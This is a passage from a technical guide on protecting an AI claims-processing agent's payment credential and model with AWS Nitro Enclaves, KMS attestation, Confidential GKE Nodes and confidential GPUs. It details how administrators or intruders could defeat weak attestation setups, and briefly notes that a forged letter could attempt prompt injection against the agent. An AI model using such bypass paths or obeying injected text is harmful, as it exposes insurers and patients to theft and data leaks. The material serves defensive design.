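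| PCR3 | The parent's IAM role | When it creates the role | Moving to a parent with another role |
| PCR4 | The parent's instance ID | After it launches the parent | Replacing the parent |
| PCR8 | The certificate for the key that signed the image | When it builds a signed image | A new certificate |

Two sample outputs in AWS's networking tutorial have the same PCR1 but different PCR0 and PCR2 values, as expected when a developer changes the application but not the kernel.

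The insurer can compute PCR3 and PCR4 itself with the extension rule. A SHA-384 value is 48 bytes long and the register starts as all zeros, so PCR3 is the hash of 48 zero bytes followed by the role's full name.

Only software inside the enclave can request an attestation document. The hypervisor puts the register values in the document and signs it, and the document comes with certificates that lead back to AWS. The application can also include a nonce, a public key and other data of its choice. It can extend some of the higher registers, for instance with the hash of a model file it has just loaded.

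### Releasing the payment credential

AWS Key Management Service (KMS) stores encryption keys and uses them on behalf of callers that each key's policy allows. To keep the payment credential out of the image, the insurer sets up key release:

1. The insurer creates a key in KMS and asks for a data key. KMS returns the data key in two forms, plain and encrypted.
2. The insurer encrypts the payment credential with the plain data key and deletes the plain copy. It stores the encrypted credential and the encrypted data key where the parent can fetch them.
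3. It adds an attestation condition to the KMS key's policy.
4. The enclave starts and generates a key pair. The private key stays in the enclave's memory.
5. The agent's software obtains an attestation document containing the public key. It sends this to KMS with the encrypted data key and a request to decrypt it.
6. KMS checks AWS's signature on the document and compares the registers with the policy.
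7. If they match, KMS encrypts the data key with the enclave's public key and returns the result. The field that normally holds the plain data key is empty.
8. The enclave decrypts the data key, and then the payment credential.

The important part of the policy might look like this:

```
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "kms:Decrypt",
  "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::210987654321:role/claims-agent"},
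  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringEqualsIgnoreCase": {
      "kms:RecipientAttestation:PCR0": "<hash of the approved image>",
      "kms:RecipientAttestation:PCR3": "<hash of the claims-agent role>"
    }
  }
}
```

A request must satisfy both conditions, and a request without an attestation document satisfies neither. AWS's guide to using KMS with enclaves gives a longer version that pins all six registers and, under a separate name, the image's hash.

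The attestation condition is almost the only thing that stops the parent's administrator from decrypting the payment credential. In AWS's networking tutorial, a program on the parent fetches temporary credentials for the IAM role and passes them to the enclave, which needs them to call KMS. The administrator therefore has the same role as the agent, and can also copy the encrypted payment credential. But the administrator can't get an attestation document with both the approved PCR0 and a public key of their own choosing.

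An administrator could copy the real agent's attestation document as it passes through the parent instance and attach it to a new request. AWS explains that even if KMS accepted the copy, it would reply with ciphertext that only the private key in the enclave can decrypt. This also protects against the reuse of old documents, because the private key disappears when the enclave stops. The protection fails if the private key leaks or is easy to guess, as in the attacks on attested TLS.

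### What happens at a software update

Suppose the insurer fixes a bug in how the agent reads hospital bills. The new image has a new PCR0 and PCR2. If the insurer starts it without updating the key policy, KMS rejects the request and the agent has no payment credential. The insurer has to add the new hash to the policy before the update, accept both hashes while it replaces the running enclaves, and then remove the old one.

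Pinning PCR4 is even more disruptive because every replacement parent has a new instance ID. A parent that starts automatically at night to handle extra claims would get no credential until someone edited the policy.

The insurer can instead sign each image and pin PCR8. The policy then keeps working after updates, because every new image is signed with the same certificate. AWS recommends using PCR3 and PCR8 together for the most flexibility. However, whoever controls the signing key decides which code receives the payment credential. Every image the insurer has signed with that certificate also still passes, including the one with the bug. To exclude old images, the insurer needs a new certificate and a new policy.

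Certificates also expire, and AWS's tool won't start an enclave from an image with an expired one. The sample command in AWS's instructions creates a certificate valid for 20 days. An insurer that copied the command unchanged might notice nothing for a month, then find that the agent won't restart after routine maintenance.

Pinning PCR0 is worth the trouble for a payment credential because it ties the credential to one build that an auditor can examine, whereas PCR8 shows only who signed the build. A small image won't need many updates. A team that ships a new agent every day will probably choose PCR8, and should then guard the signing key at least as carefully as the payment credential.

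### Enclaves have no GPU

In the talk that Kazuya transcribed, the AWS engineer Alex Graf says that an enclave gets only CPU, memory and vsock. He recommends another AWS feature, EC2 instance attestation, to customers who need a GPU. AWS's current user guide bars only some GPU instance types from hosting enclaves, but on the others the enclave still receives only CPU cores and memory, and the GPU stays with the parent instance.

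AWS chose this limit deliberately. In another talk transcribed by Kazuya, AWS product manager William Yap explains that AI customers wanted GPUs, networking and storage, and that an enclave with all three would look more and more like an ordinary instance. AWS instead made ordinary instances attestable, and the feature became generally available in September 2025 (AWS, 2025).

An attested instance relies on NitroTPM, a virtual trusted platform module that AWS attaches to the machine. The customer builds a machine image whose startup program is a single file containing the kernel, its startup files and a command line that includes a hash of the main file system. NitroTPM measures the startup program into PCR4, so this one value covers the whole image. According to AWS's *Attestable AMIs*, the kernel checks the integrity of the file system during startup.

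These registers don't mean the same things as an enclave's. PCR4 identifies the software on an attested instance, but in an enclave it identifies the parent instance. PCR12 covers any command line that the startup program receives from outside, and PCR7 covers the rules for which certificates may sign startup software. According to AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*, PCR0 and PCR1 hold constant values because AWS controls the earliest startup code and wants to be able to update it. The customer therefore can't tell from the attestation document which version of that code ran.

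KMS can release keys to attested instances as it does to enclaves, using conditions on the NitroTPM registers. In AWS's demonstration, a model owner encrypted a copy of the open-weight model Mistral 7B, about 4 gigabytes on disk, and allowed KMS to decrypt it only for an instance with approved measurements. That instance had an NVIDIA A10G GPU. The presenters also packaged the same application for an instance without a GPU and for an enclave.

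### Three ways to build the claims agent

The insurer can run the whole agent with a small model inside an enclave, keep only the credential and some checks in the enclave, or run everything on an attested instance.

| Design | What it shields from the insurer's own administrators | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole agent and a CPU model in an enclave | Medical files, prompts, model, decisions and payment credential | Timing and destinations of traffic; encrypted records that the parent can delete or roll back |
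| Credential and payment checks in an enclave, the rest outside | Payment credential and the checks | Medical files, prompts and decisions; any payment that passes the checks |
| Whole agent on an attested instance, with a GPU if needed | Everything on the instance, if the image allows no administrator access | Anything reachable through a login or service that the insurer left in the image |

Running the whole agent inside the enclave gives the most privacy and requires the least trust in the insurer's staff, but the model has to run on CPU cores. That may be good enough for extracting dates and amounts from bills. It is a poor choice for weighing a long medical history, because a model large enough to do that well would be very slow. If the agent calls a bigger model elsewhere, it sends the medical files outside the enclave in the prompt.

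Enclaves suit the split design best. Graf says they are for a small piece of sensitive code inside an application that the owner may not fully trust, and an agent can reasonably be described as such an application. Another speaker at the conference said that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, uses a wallet based on Nitro Enclaves for payments by agents. In the insurer's version, the model and control code propose a payment, and the enclave checks the amount and payee before using the credential.

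An attacker who takes over the parent still can't steal the credential, but can propose payments that pass the checks. If the limits are $5,000 per payment and $50,000 per day, the attacker can take up to $50,000 a day until someone notices. If the enclave keeps the daily total in its own memory, the attacker could take more by restarting the enclave, which resets the total to zero. The payment system should therefore enforce the daily limit. The enclave can also require something the attacker can't produce, such as a digital signature from the hospital or from a claims handler who uses a separate computer.

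These checks also limit the damage from prompt injection. A forged letter may mislead the model, but the enclave applies ordinary rules to the proposed payment and doesn't take the letter as input, so text in a medical file can't override those rules.

An attested instance can run a large model, but its image takes much more work to audit because it includes a full operating system, GPU drivers and a model server. The customer is responsible for configuring the image, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation*. Yap recommends leaving out remote-login software instead of just disabling it, installing only necessary packages, running a firewall inside the instance, making file systems read-only, and authenticating and logging every request. An image that contains remote-login software still passes attestation. An outside auditor will also want to rebuild the image. AWS's demonstration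 used two build tools, but the presenters described only Nix as producing reproducible builds.

The split design is best if the main worry is theft of money, because the enclave's code can be short enough to read in full. An insurer that also wants to hide medical files from its own administrators needs the attested instance, but it can still keep the payment credential in an enclave on another machine.

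### AWS vouches for itself

All three designs depend on AWS's claim that its own staff can't read customers' memory. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) describes the design behind this claim. AWS moved networking and storage functions onto separate cards, which left a small hypervisor with no shell and no remote login. AWS operators manage the hosts through a fixed set of commands that AWS authenticates and logs.

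One objection is that AWS designs the hardware, writes the hypervisor, signs the attestation document and runs the key service (KMS) that checks it. KMS accepts only documents signed by AWS, and AWS states that customers can't supply their own certificate for this purpose. The insurer can check Nitro documents on its own key server instead of using KMS, but it still has to trust AWS's signature. Running its own verifier therefore helps it less than with SEV-SNP, where AMD's chip signs the report.

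AWS offers more than a promise to support its claim. It hired NCC Group in late 2022 to do an architecture review (Redford, 2023, *Public Report*), which found no gaps "as a matter of design", in the words AWS quotes. The finding covers the design and doesn't establish that every machine in every data centre follows it. The review is also more than three years old, and AWS has since added instance attestation and rewritten an important part of the hypervisor.

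The new Nitro Isolation Engine controls all access to virtual machines' memory. In June 2026, Saidi announced in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the engine was available on all instances with AWS's Graviton5 processor. AWS has written a machine-checked proof, 330,000 lines long, that the engine protects each virtual machine's private data from unauthorised reading and writing. The proof covers the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and assumes that the hardware and the compiler are correct. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Becker, Chong and colleagues, 2026) discusses extending the proof to the management of PCI devices, which include GPUs.

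The proof is strong evidence against a bug in the code it covers, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the insurer can't check for itself that its host runs the proven code. The registers measure the customer's software, and the only evidence about the hypervisor is AWS's signature. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and the proofs, which would help outsiders judge the design but wouldn't give the insurer a measurement of its own host.

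An insurer worried about a curious or bribed AWS employee has good reason to accept the claim. But evidence that AWS signs won't protect an insurer from AWS as a company, including if a government order forces AWS to act.

### Common misconfigurations

Running an enclave in debug mode is the easiest mistake to make, because AWS's networking tutorial does it. Debug mode lets the parent instance read the enclave's console, and the tutorial's program prints everything it receives to that console, including temporary AWS credentials. This is convenient for testing, but in production it would expose data that the enclave is meant to keep from the parent.

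AWS fills the registers in a debug enclave's attestation document with zeros so that the document can't match a key policy that lists the real measurements. This can puzzle developers, because the status command on the parent still displays the normal measurements while KMS refuses every request. An insurer that runs its own key server has to make sure the server rejects zeros too. If someone adds zeros to the approved values to make a test work, any debug enclave will match, whatever code it contains.

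The insurer can also make mistakes in the key policy. If it creates a KMS key without writing a policy, AWS supplies one that gives the owning account full access and lets it grant decryption to its users. Adding a statement with an attestation condition doesn't cancel that access, because a request needs only one statement that allows it. AWS suggests excluding decryption from the general grant, but an administrator who can edit the policy can restore it, so the people who manage the key shouldn't also manage the parent instance.

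A policy that checks only PCR3 and PCR4 also fails to protect the payment credential, because those values identify the parent instance rather than the code in the enclave. The parent's administrator can write a program that prints the credential, run it in an enclave on the same parent, and pass attestation.

The enclave's vsock interface can also be a weakness. The tutorial's program accepts vsock connections from any machine number, and an agent that does the same will accept commands from any program on the parent that can reach the socket. Graf warns that a developer could put a remote-login server behind vsock, which would restore the administrator access that the enclave removed.

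Before version 1.1.0, AWS's tool for computing reference values for attested instances left out PCR12, according to an advisory reproduced by Miggo, a security company. A customer who built a policy from the tool's output might therefore check only PCR4 and miss a changed command line. The remedy is to require PCR12 to be all zeros, which in this register means that the startup program received no extra command line.

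## How do an agent and its model run on Confidential GKE Nodes?

Confidential GKE Nodes is a Google Cloud product that encrypts the memory of the machines that run containers. With it, the insurer can run the claims agent in ordinary containers next to a large model on a protected GPU, which an AWS enclave can't do. The product protects whole machines, so the insurer has to do extra work to prove that a particular agent is running on one of them.

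Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE) is Google's hosted version of Kubernetes. Each machine in a Kubernetes cluster is a node, and a pod is one or more containers that always run together on a single node. The control plane, which Google operates in GKE, determines which pods should exist, assigns each to a node and has that node start it. The insurer could run the agent's control code and the model server as separate containers in one pod.

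### The boundary is the whole node

A GKE node is a virtual machine, and a confidential node is a confidential virtual machine that uses SEV, SEV-SNP or TDX. The node's operating system, its Kubernetes software and every pod are all inside the same boundary. Google's hypervisor can read only ciphertext, but any program with enough privileges on the node can read the medical files.

Google Cloud says that Confidential GKE Nodes don't change how GKE secures control planes, and it refers customers who want to know who has accessed theirs to a logging service. Anyone with the right Kubernetes permissions can open a shell in the agent's container or, if the cluster's rules allow it, start a privileged pod on the same node and read the agent's memory from there. An intruder who takes over the control plane can do the same without attacking the encryption.

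The insurer can turn the feature on for a whole cluster, for a node pool (a group of similar nodes) or for a single workload. The cluster setting is irreversible and covers every node. If only some pools are confidential, the pod has to ask for them, or Kubernetes may place it on an ordinary node. The request is one setting in the pod's description:

```
nodeSelector:
  cloud.google.com/gke-confidential-nodes-instance-type: "TDX"
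```

Google also documents a looser rule that accepts any confidential node, including one with plain SEV, so the insurer should name TDX or SEV-SNP. The setting matches a label on the node, which is only a text field in the cluster's records. The label helps the scheduler find the right machine but isn't attestation evidence.

### Narrower boundaries

Confidential containers place the trust boundary around each pod. Kata Containers, an open-source project, gives each pod its own lightweight virtual machine with its own kernel. The confidential version starts that virtual machine on SEV-SNP or TDX hardware. As kvant's *Who verifies the verifier?* (2026) explains, attestation then removes the host, the hypervisor and the cluster's operators from the trusted computing base. Trustee, the open-source verifier, can check the pod's evidence before anyone sends the pod a secret. NVIDIA's *Deploy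 Confidential Containers* says that Trustee typically runs in a separate, trusted environment, because the untrusted operators would control a verifier inside the cluster.

The control plane still chooses which image the pod's virtual machine starts and with what settings, so software inside the virtual machine has to check those choices against a policy that the attestation evidence covers. The flaw that Edgeless Systems disclosed in Contrast in August 2026 was in such policies.

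NVIDIA supports this design with GPUs, and its *Release Notes* describe version 1.0.0 of its reference architecture as the first general release. The host passes the GPU directly to the pod's virtual machine and must not have its own NVIDIA driver. But the installation guide starts with the host's BIOS settings, which GKE customers don't normally control because their nodes are rented virtual machines. The design suits an insurer with its own servers better.

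Google's Confidential Space draws the boundary around one container on one virtual machine. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space security overview* distinguishes the workload's author, its operator and the owner of the data, none of whom has to trust the others. Suppose the software firm operates the claims agent in its own Google Cloud project, and the insurer owns the payment credential:

1. The insurer encrypts the credential with a key in Google's key service and writes a rule that names the hash of the approved container image.
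2. The software firm starts a confidential virtual machine from Google's Confidential Space image.
3. A program called the launcher downloads the container and measures it, along with its configuration, into a register.
4. Google Cloud Attestation, Google's verifier, checks the evidence and issues a signed token that lists the container's hash and settings.
5. Google's access system compares the token with the insurer's rule and, if they match, lets the agent use the key.

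The software firm has full administrative rights over the project but can't log in to the machine, because Google disabled remote login in the machine's image. The launcher runs a single container and then terminates. But the firm controls the settings it passes to the container at startup. If the agent reads the payment system's address from an environment variable, the firm could change the address without changing the container image. The attestation token includes environment variables and command-line arguments, according to Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims*, so the insurer's rule can cover them too.

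The rule also has to exclude Google's debug image. According to Google Cloud, the token's debug field is "disabled-since-boot" for production images and "enabled" for debug images, so the rule should require "disabled-since-boot".

| | Confidential GKE Nodes | Confidential containers | Confidential Space |
|---|---|---|---|
| What lies inside the boundary | The node and all its pods | One pod and its kernel | One container and Google's hardened system |
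| Can cluster or project administrators get in? | Yes, through Kubernetes | No, if the pod's policy is sound | No, if the policy excludes debug images |
| What the insurer can tie a key to | The node's startup software | The pod's image and settings | The container's image and settings |
| Who has to build the missing pieces | The insurer | Whoever runs the hosts | Mostly Google |

Confidential Space is the easiest way to release a credential to a particular agent, but Google remains in the trusted computing base because, in the standard design, it provides the hypervisor, virtual security chip, firmware and verifier. A customer can depend less on Google by choosing TDX hardware and Intel's verifier. Confidential Space also isn't Kubernetes, so an insurer that wants hundreds of agents to start and stop with demand needs another way to manage the machines.

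### What evidence can a pod obtain?

An insurer that chooses GKE needs evidence about the node, and the kind of evidence it can get depends on the node's confidential computing technology. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* classifies the three technologies by what protects their measurements.

| Node technology | Google's classification | Who signs the evidence a pod can get | What that evidence covers |
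|---|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV | Software attested | Google's virtual security chip | Firmware, bootloader and kernel |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Hybrid | AMD's security processor | The firmware at launch |
| Intel TDX | Hardware attested | Intel's quoting enclave on the host | Firmware, bootloader and kernel |

On nodes that use plain SEV, AMD's security processor only encrypts memory, so there is no hardware-signed evidence about the CPU side. The firmware measures itself, a virtual chip managed by Google's hypervisor stores and signs the results, and Google's certificate authority certifies the signing key. The evidence therefore can't reveal an intruder who controls the hypervisor.

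Google warns that register values change with every software update and suggests basing policies on more stable ones, such as PCR 0 or PCR 7. PCR 0 is stable because it depends only on a firmware version number, a code for the type of confidential computing (1 for SEV, 3 for TDX, 4 for SEV-SNP) and a fixed separator. Google publishes a short program that calculates it from these inputs. A policy that checks only PCR 0 would accept any kernel and any agent.

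On SEV-SNP, AMD's signature covers Google's firmware, while the measurements of the bootloader and kernel go into the virtual TPM (vTPM). Pods on these nodes can't access the vTPM, because that access is limited to plain SEV nodes, according to Google Cloud's *Access vTPMs and attestation information in Confidential GKE Nodes*. A pod on an SEV-SNP node can therefore show that a genuine AMD chip started Google's firmware, but it has no signed record of the kernel loaded afterwards.

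TDX is the best choice for attestation on GKE. Intel's TDX module on the processor records a measurement of the firmware in one register and measurements of the later boot stages in others, so a single signed report, called a quote, covers the whole startup. The module also leaves a fourth runtime register for customers' own software to extend.

To give the agent access to attestation reports, the insurer installs a plugin that makes the node's attestation device visible to Kubernetes. The pod's description then requests the device, as it would a GPU, and the pod gets a file through which it can request reports (`/dev/sev-guest` for SEV-SNP or `/dev/tdx_guest` for TDX). A Standard cluster can run SEV-SNP and TDX nodes from GKE version 1.32.2, but pods can't get hardware reports before version 1.33.5, so on the versions in between, the agent can't prove that its memory is encrypted.

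The report also describes the node, not the pod. An attacker with permission to create pods could start one on the agent's node, request the same device, and obtain a genuine TDX quote containing the approved measurements and the attacker's own public key. If the insurer's key server checks only the quote, it will encrypt the payment credential with the attacker's key.

One remedy is to extend the spare register with a hash of the application. Phala, which sells confidential computing for AI, does this on Google Cloud's TDX machines with its dstack software. The program that takes the measurement must be part of the measured startup software and run before any pod, because a malicious pod that measured itself could record the approved hash. The program must also control which pods start afterwards. On GKE the insurer would have to build this itself, and it would interfere with how Google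 manages nodes. The insurer might do better to rely on GKE only for protections that don't depend on the image, such as protection from the hypervisor, and keep the payment credential in Confidential Space.

The insurer also needs a verifier. For Confidential GKE Nodes, Google Cloud lists only plain SEV, whose evidence Google signs anyway, as supported by its own attestation service. For ordinary confidential virtual machines, one Google page says the service also supports TDX, but Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* says it works only with SEV. On a TDX or SEV-SNP node, the insurer should plan to run its own verifier or use another company's.

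That verifier will find a hash of Google's firmware in the quote and can compare it with the signed statement Google publishes for each approved build. The security firm CENSUS tested this on Google Cloud in April 2025, and its *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) reports that the check worked but that Google didn't publish the firmware's source code. The hash therefore showed that the machine had started Google's firmware, but outsiders had to trust Google about what that firmware does. CENSUS had more success with the parts a customer supplies. It built its own kernel image and correctly predicted the value of the register that covers it.

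### How a GPU joins the protected area

A GPU normally lets the host's administrators read its memory and change its settings. A confidential GPU closes this access and encrypts its traffic with the confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA publishes only an outline of how this works, so researchers from IBM and Ohio State University reconstructed the details by monitoring the driver on a machine with H100 GPUs. According to Gu, Valdez and colleagues, in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), the GPU starts roughly like this:

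1. An administrator sets the GPU to confidential mode. The setting takes effect when the GPU next resets.
2. Small security processors on the GPU start one after another. Each piece of firmware must carry a valid NVIDIA signature before it runs.
3. The NVIDIA driver inside the confidential virtual machine opens a session with the GPU using SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a standard by which hardware devices authenticate themselves and agree on keys. The two sides compute a shared secret and derive all their other keys from it.
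4. A firewall on the GPU blocks the host from protected GPU memory and from most of the control registers.
5. Software in the virtual machine asks the GPU for its certificates and a signed attestation report, and checks both.
6. If the checks succeed, the software sets the GPU to "ready". The GPU runs no work before then.

In step 5, the GPU signs its report with a key derived from its firmware measurements and a secret that NVIDIA burns into each chip during manufacture. Five certificates link that key to NVIDIA's root certificate, and the verifier uses its own copy of the root so that a compromised driver can't substitute a false one. The verifier also checks with an NVIDIA service whether any of the certificates has been revoked.

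The report contains 64 measurement records. NVIDIA supplies the reference values in signed files called Reference Integrity Manifests, one for the driver version and one for the version of the VBIOS, the GPU's startup firmware. The verifier downloads the two files that match the GPU and compares the measurements with the reference values. If any measurement doesn't match, the GPU fails the check.

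Suppose the agent sends the model a prompt that contains a medical file. The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory, so the driver encrypts the prompt and places it in a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the virtual machine, the GPU and the host can all reach. The host sees only ciphertext there. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the prompt, checks that nobody has altered it and decrypts it into protected memory. The model's reply returns the same way. Each side keeps a counter that changes with every message, so the host can't replay an old prompt.

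The H100 uses 44 keys for this traffic, with different ones for each direction and purpose. Gu and colleagues found the same number, as did CENSUS. The H100 holds the data in plain text, in memory chips that share a package with the processor. The RTX PRO 6000 has external memory chips, and NVIDIA encrypts the traffic to them.

The researchers also looked for gaps by reading the H100's whole 16-megabyte register space from the host, with and without confidential mode. With the mode on, 99.78% of the fields returned zero, but 1,042 still returned other values, and NVIDIA hasn't fully documented what those fields do. Commands between the driver and the GPU were encrypted, but much of the information about them, including pointers into the command queue, was not. Gu and colleagues conclude that a malicious host could track these commands and perhaps reorder, repeat or drop some. The duration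 of large transfers also revealed something about their size. The researchers couldn't assess the path that carries most of an application's own data, because NVIDIA's software for it is closed.

### Why the CPU and GPU need a joint check

A valid GPU report doesn't show that the prompt is safe, because the driver that negotiates the session keys runs in the virtual machine, outside the GPU. CENSUS points out that the report doesn't guarantee the driver's integrity, so a malicious driver could leak the keys while the GPU still passes every check. The CPU's evidence therefore has to cover the driver. Google recommends Secure Boot for this purpose, because it lets the machine load only drivers signed by its operating system's publisher.

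A TDX quote alone doesn't establish that the attached GPU is in confidential mode. Intel (2026) prefers a composite check. Its Trust Authority service verifies the CPU's quote, forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's attestation service and puts both results in one signed token.

The two pieces of evidence must also come from the same machine. Otherwise, an attacker could give the agent an unprotected GPU and present a report from a protected one on another machine. CENSUS built a chain to prevent this on Google Cloud, since Intel's composite check didn't work there in April 2025.

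In the CENSUS design, the client sends a nonce to a server program in the TDX machine. The program creates a key pair and a certificate, and requests a quote that contains the nonce and a hash of the certificate. After verifying the quote, the client opens an encrypted connection and checks that the server presents the same certificate. Over this connection, the program collects the GPU's evidence, confirms that the GPU is ready and not in development mode, and returns NVIDIA's signed result. The client sends work only after these steps are complete.

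In this design, the server program links the CPU to the GPU. The client trusts it to request attestation from the GPU attached to the program's own machine. The client can trust the program only if the CPU's measurements cover it. On a GKE node, the program would run in a pod, which the node's quote doesn't cover. The link would then be no stronger than the insurer's control over who can start pods on that node.

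Confidential Space reports the GPU's status in its token, but the field for confidential mode "attests to the GPU driver only, not the entire GPU device", according to Google. That field can also have the value DEVTOOLS, which means that the GPU follows the confidential procedure with the protections disabled, so the insurer's attestation policy should require the value ON.

### Which GPUs Google offers

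Google offered two confidential GPU machines in December 2026. Google Cloud's release notes give the dates, and Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* the zones.

| | A3 High | G4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | One NVIDIA H100 (80 GB) | One NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 |
| CPU protection | Intel TDX | Plain AMD SEV |
| Generally available since | 31 July 2025 | 7 August 2026 |
| Zones | 3 | 35 |
| GKE modes | Standard and Autopilot | Standard |

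In Autopilot mode, Google also manages the nodes. According to Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters*, Autopilot customers must request the H100 through a ComputeClass, which describes the nodes a workload needs.

The G4 machine is much easier to find but gives weaker evidence. In Lugani and Narjala's June announcement, the chief executive of Vertebrae, a customer, said the company chose G4 because it needed "hardware-signed attestation" of both CPU and GPU. By Google's own classification, G4 supplies this only for the GPU. The CPU's evidence, which is needed to verify the driver, comes from Google's virtual chip. Plain SEV also doesn't stop the hypervisor from tampering with memory pages. NVIDIA lists SEV-SNP among the host technologies for this GPU, so Google may be able to offer a stronger version later. For the claims agent, the H100 with TDX is the better choice.

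The model has to fit on one GPU. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which is too much for an H100. At one byte per parameter it takes up 70 gigabytes, which leaves about 10 for the conversation and everything else. The insurer can't spread a larger model over several machines, because Google doesn't support multi-node clusters of confidential GPU machines. NVIDIA's design for confidential containers, by contrast, can assign eight GPUs to a single pod.

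Agents also cannot divide a GPU between separate pods. Google Cloud's *Encrypt GPU workload data in use with Confidential GKE Nodes* rules out time-sharing and multi-instance mode, which splits a GPU into isolated parts. CENSUS tried to turn on multi-instance mode in 2025 and got an error. Agents can still share one model server, but their prompts then pass through the same process.

Google's pages agree on how customers may buy H100 machines but conflict on the RTX PRO 6000. For the H100, the insurer can use spot machines, which Google may reclaim at any time, or flex-start machines, which start when capacity becomes free and run for at most seven days. It can't reserve them. For the RTX PRO 6000, Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU* also allows on-demand purchase and reservations, but the GKE page lists only spot, preemptible and flex-start machines for manually configured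 nodes, whichever GPU they have. Lugani and Narjala announced all the options for G4 and included GKE nodes in the announcement.

The most likely explanation is that Google wrote the GKE rules for the H100 and hasn't updated them. Two other Google pages still describe G4 as a preview, months after its general release. An insurer that needs on-demand G4 nodes should try creating one before designing anything around them.

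With the H100, an agent has to tolerate losing its node at any moment. Google also can't move a running confidential GPU machine to other hardware during maintenance, so the node becomes unavailable. If maintenance takes more than five minutes, GKE may recreate the pods elsewhere. Each new node has to start, pass CPU and GPU attestation and obtain the payment credential again, and the agent loses any unsaved work.

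### How attestation fails in daily use

Frequent restarts make the insurer dependent on attestation working every time. If a check fails for a harmless reason, the payment credential stays safe but claims processing stops. Google's release notes list several such failures.

Remote attestation can fail because of the guest operating system. On 14 July 2025, Google announced that SEV-SNP and TDX machines running Ubuntu 25.04 or SLES 15 SP7 had not supported it since 20 June, more than three weeks earlier. The remedy was to return to an older version, such as Ubuntu 24.04. Debian 12 also has no attestation support for SEV-SNP because it lacks a necessary component.

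In October 2025, a firmware update changed the format of SEV-SNP reports from version 3 to version 4. The update changed nothing in the agent, and the new reports were genuine, but Google warned that software written for the old format might break. Customers who used Google's open-source parser had to update it to version 0.14.0, and those who had written their own had to revise it using AMD's specification.

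From August 2026, a kernel migration and security updates could make SEV-SNP machines slower to start, a problem Google expected to resolve by November. If the insurer's key server gives each new machine a fixed time to attest, healthy machines could miss the deadline. AMD's security processor could also cause delays, because all the virtual machines on a server share it and Google notes that the host can throttle their access. The host can also update the processor's firmware at any time, so a policy should require a minimum version rather than an exact one.

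GPUs add more ways to fail. In May 2026, five days after H100 support in Confidential Space became generally available, Google Cloud's *Confidential Space release notes* described a fault in which the workload failed to start, with a message that GPU driver installation wasn't supported. Restarting the virtual machine fixed it. Google also lists a known problem in which GPU attestation reports a mismatch in measurement record 9. The customer has to stop the machine completely and start it again. Rebooting from inside the machine doesn't help, so an automatic system that only does that won't fix the problem.

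Intel's composite check also depends on NVIDIA's service. If that service is slow or down, Intel returns no token, and the nonce may expire while the client waits. Intel can run the GPU check on a local verifier instead, but that verifier still gets its reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA.

The insurer can catch many of these problems by testing each new guest image, driver and parser on a spare node that goes through the full key release. It should also keep the previous approved image available, unless it withdrew that image for a security flaw. The key server can't distinguish a record 9 mismatch caused by Google's known fault from one caused by altered firmware, so the on-call engineer should restart the machine rather than remove the check. Changing the key server's policy should require a second person's approval, especially when there is a backlog of claims.

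## How can a user check which model is running?

An AI agent can pass every attestation check and still run the wrong model. The hardware measures the software that starts the machine, but the machine loads the model weights from disk later. An employee may have left an old model file on the disk, or an intruder who controls the host may have replaced the file. Model hash pinning prevents this by setting the expected hash of the model files in advance and refusing to load any files that don't match.

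The insurer has a bigger problem if it rents the model from an inference provider, a company that runs models and charges for each request. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a provider can bill for the version of Llama with 405 billion parameters and run the one with 70 billion. It can also quantise the model, which means storing each weight in fewer bits to save memory. A provider may also send some requests to another version because its machines are overloaded, without intending to cheat.

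### Four things called pinning

Engineers use the word "pinning" for four practices that give very different levels of assurance.

| What the user pins | What it fixes | Whose word it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| A dated model name in an API, such as `example-model-2026-09-15` | The version the user asks for | The provider's |
| A repository commit | The files in a public repository | The repository host's, and the server operator's that it used those files |
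| A signature on the model files | The files and who signed them | The signer's, and the server operator's that it used those files |
| A hash enforced inside a TEE | The files that the measured software can load | The chip maker's, and that of whoever audited the measured software |

A dated model name protects the insurer from a surprise upgrade but not from a dishonest provider, which can run a different model and still return the expected name with every reply.

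A commit is a snapshot of a project's files. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, identifies each commit by a value derived from the files, so changing a file changes the identifier. An insurer that downloads the model itself and checks it against the commit knows which files it has. If a provider downloads the model, the insurer has to trust the provider's statement about which commit it used.

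A signature also identifies the publisher. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a standard format for signing models, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. The signing tool lists every file in the model with its hash and signs the list. The signature is stored in a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to repackage the model. NVIDIA signs model versions this way so that customers can verify the weights, configuration and tokenizer together.

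The signer can use a company certificate, a bare key, or Sigstore, a free service that ties a signature to a login identity instead of a long-lived key. Anyone can sign a tampered model under their own name, so with Sigstore the person verifying the model has to state which identity they expect and which login service confirms it, as the commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* show.

A signature check verifies the model files only at the moment it runs, usually just after the download. Tinfoil (2026), a company that serves open-weight models from TEEs, warns that a malicious hypervisor can alter the disk after the check and before the model server reads it. Only the hash enforced inside a TEE lets a remote user check what the server can load. The other methods are still useful for choosing which hash to enforce, and a signed release from the publisher is a good source for it.

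### What the hash has to cover

Fixing the weights doesn't fix the model's behaviour. For that, the insurer has to pin seven things:

- **Weight shards.** Publishers split a large model into many files, and the hash has to cover all of them.
- **Tokenizer.** This converts text into the numbers that the model works on. With an altered tokenizer, the same weights receive different input.
- **Configuration.** Among other things, this sets how much text the model can consider at once. A provider can save memory by quietly reducing the limit.
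- **Quantisation.** Some serving programs can quantise weights while loading them. The file on disk then has the right hash, but the model in memory is a coarser one, so the hash has to cover this setting too.
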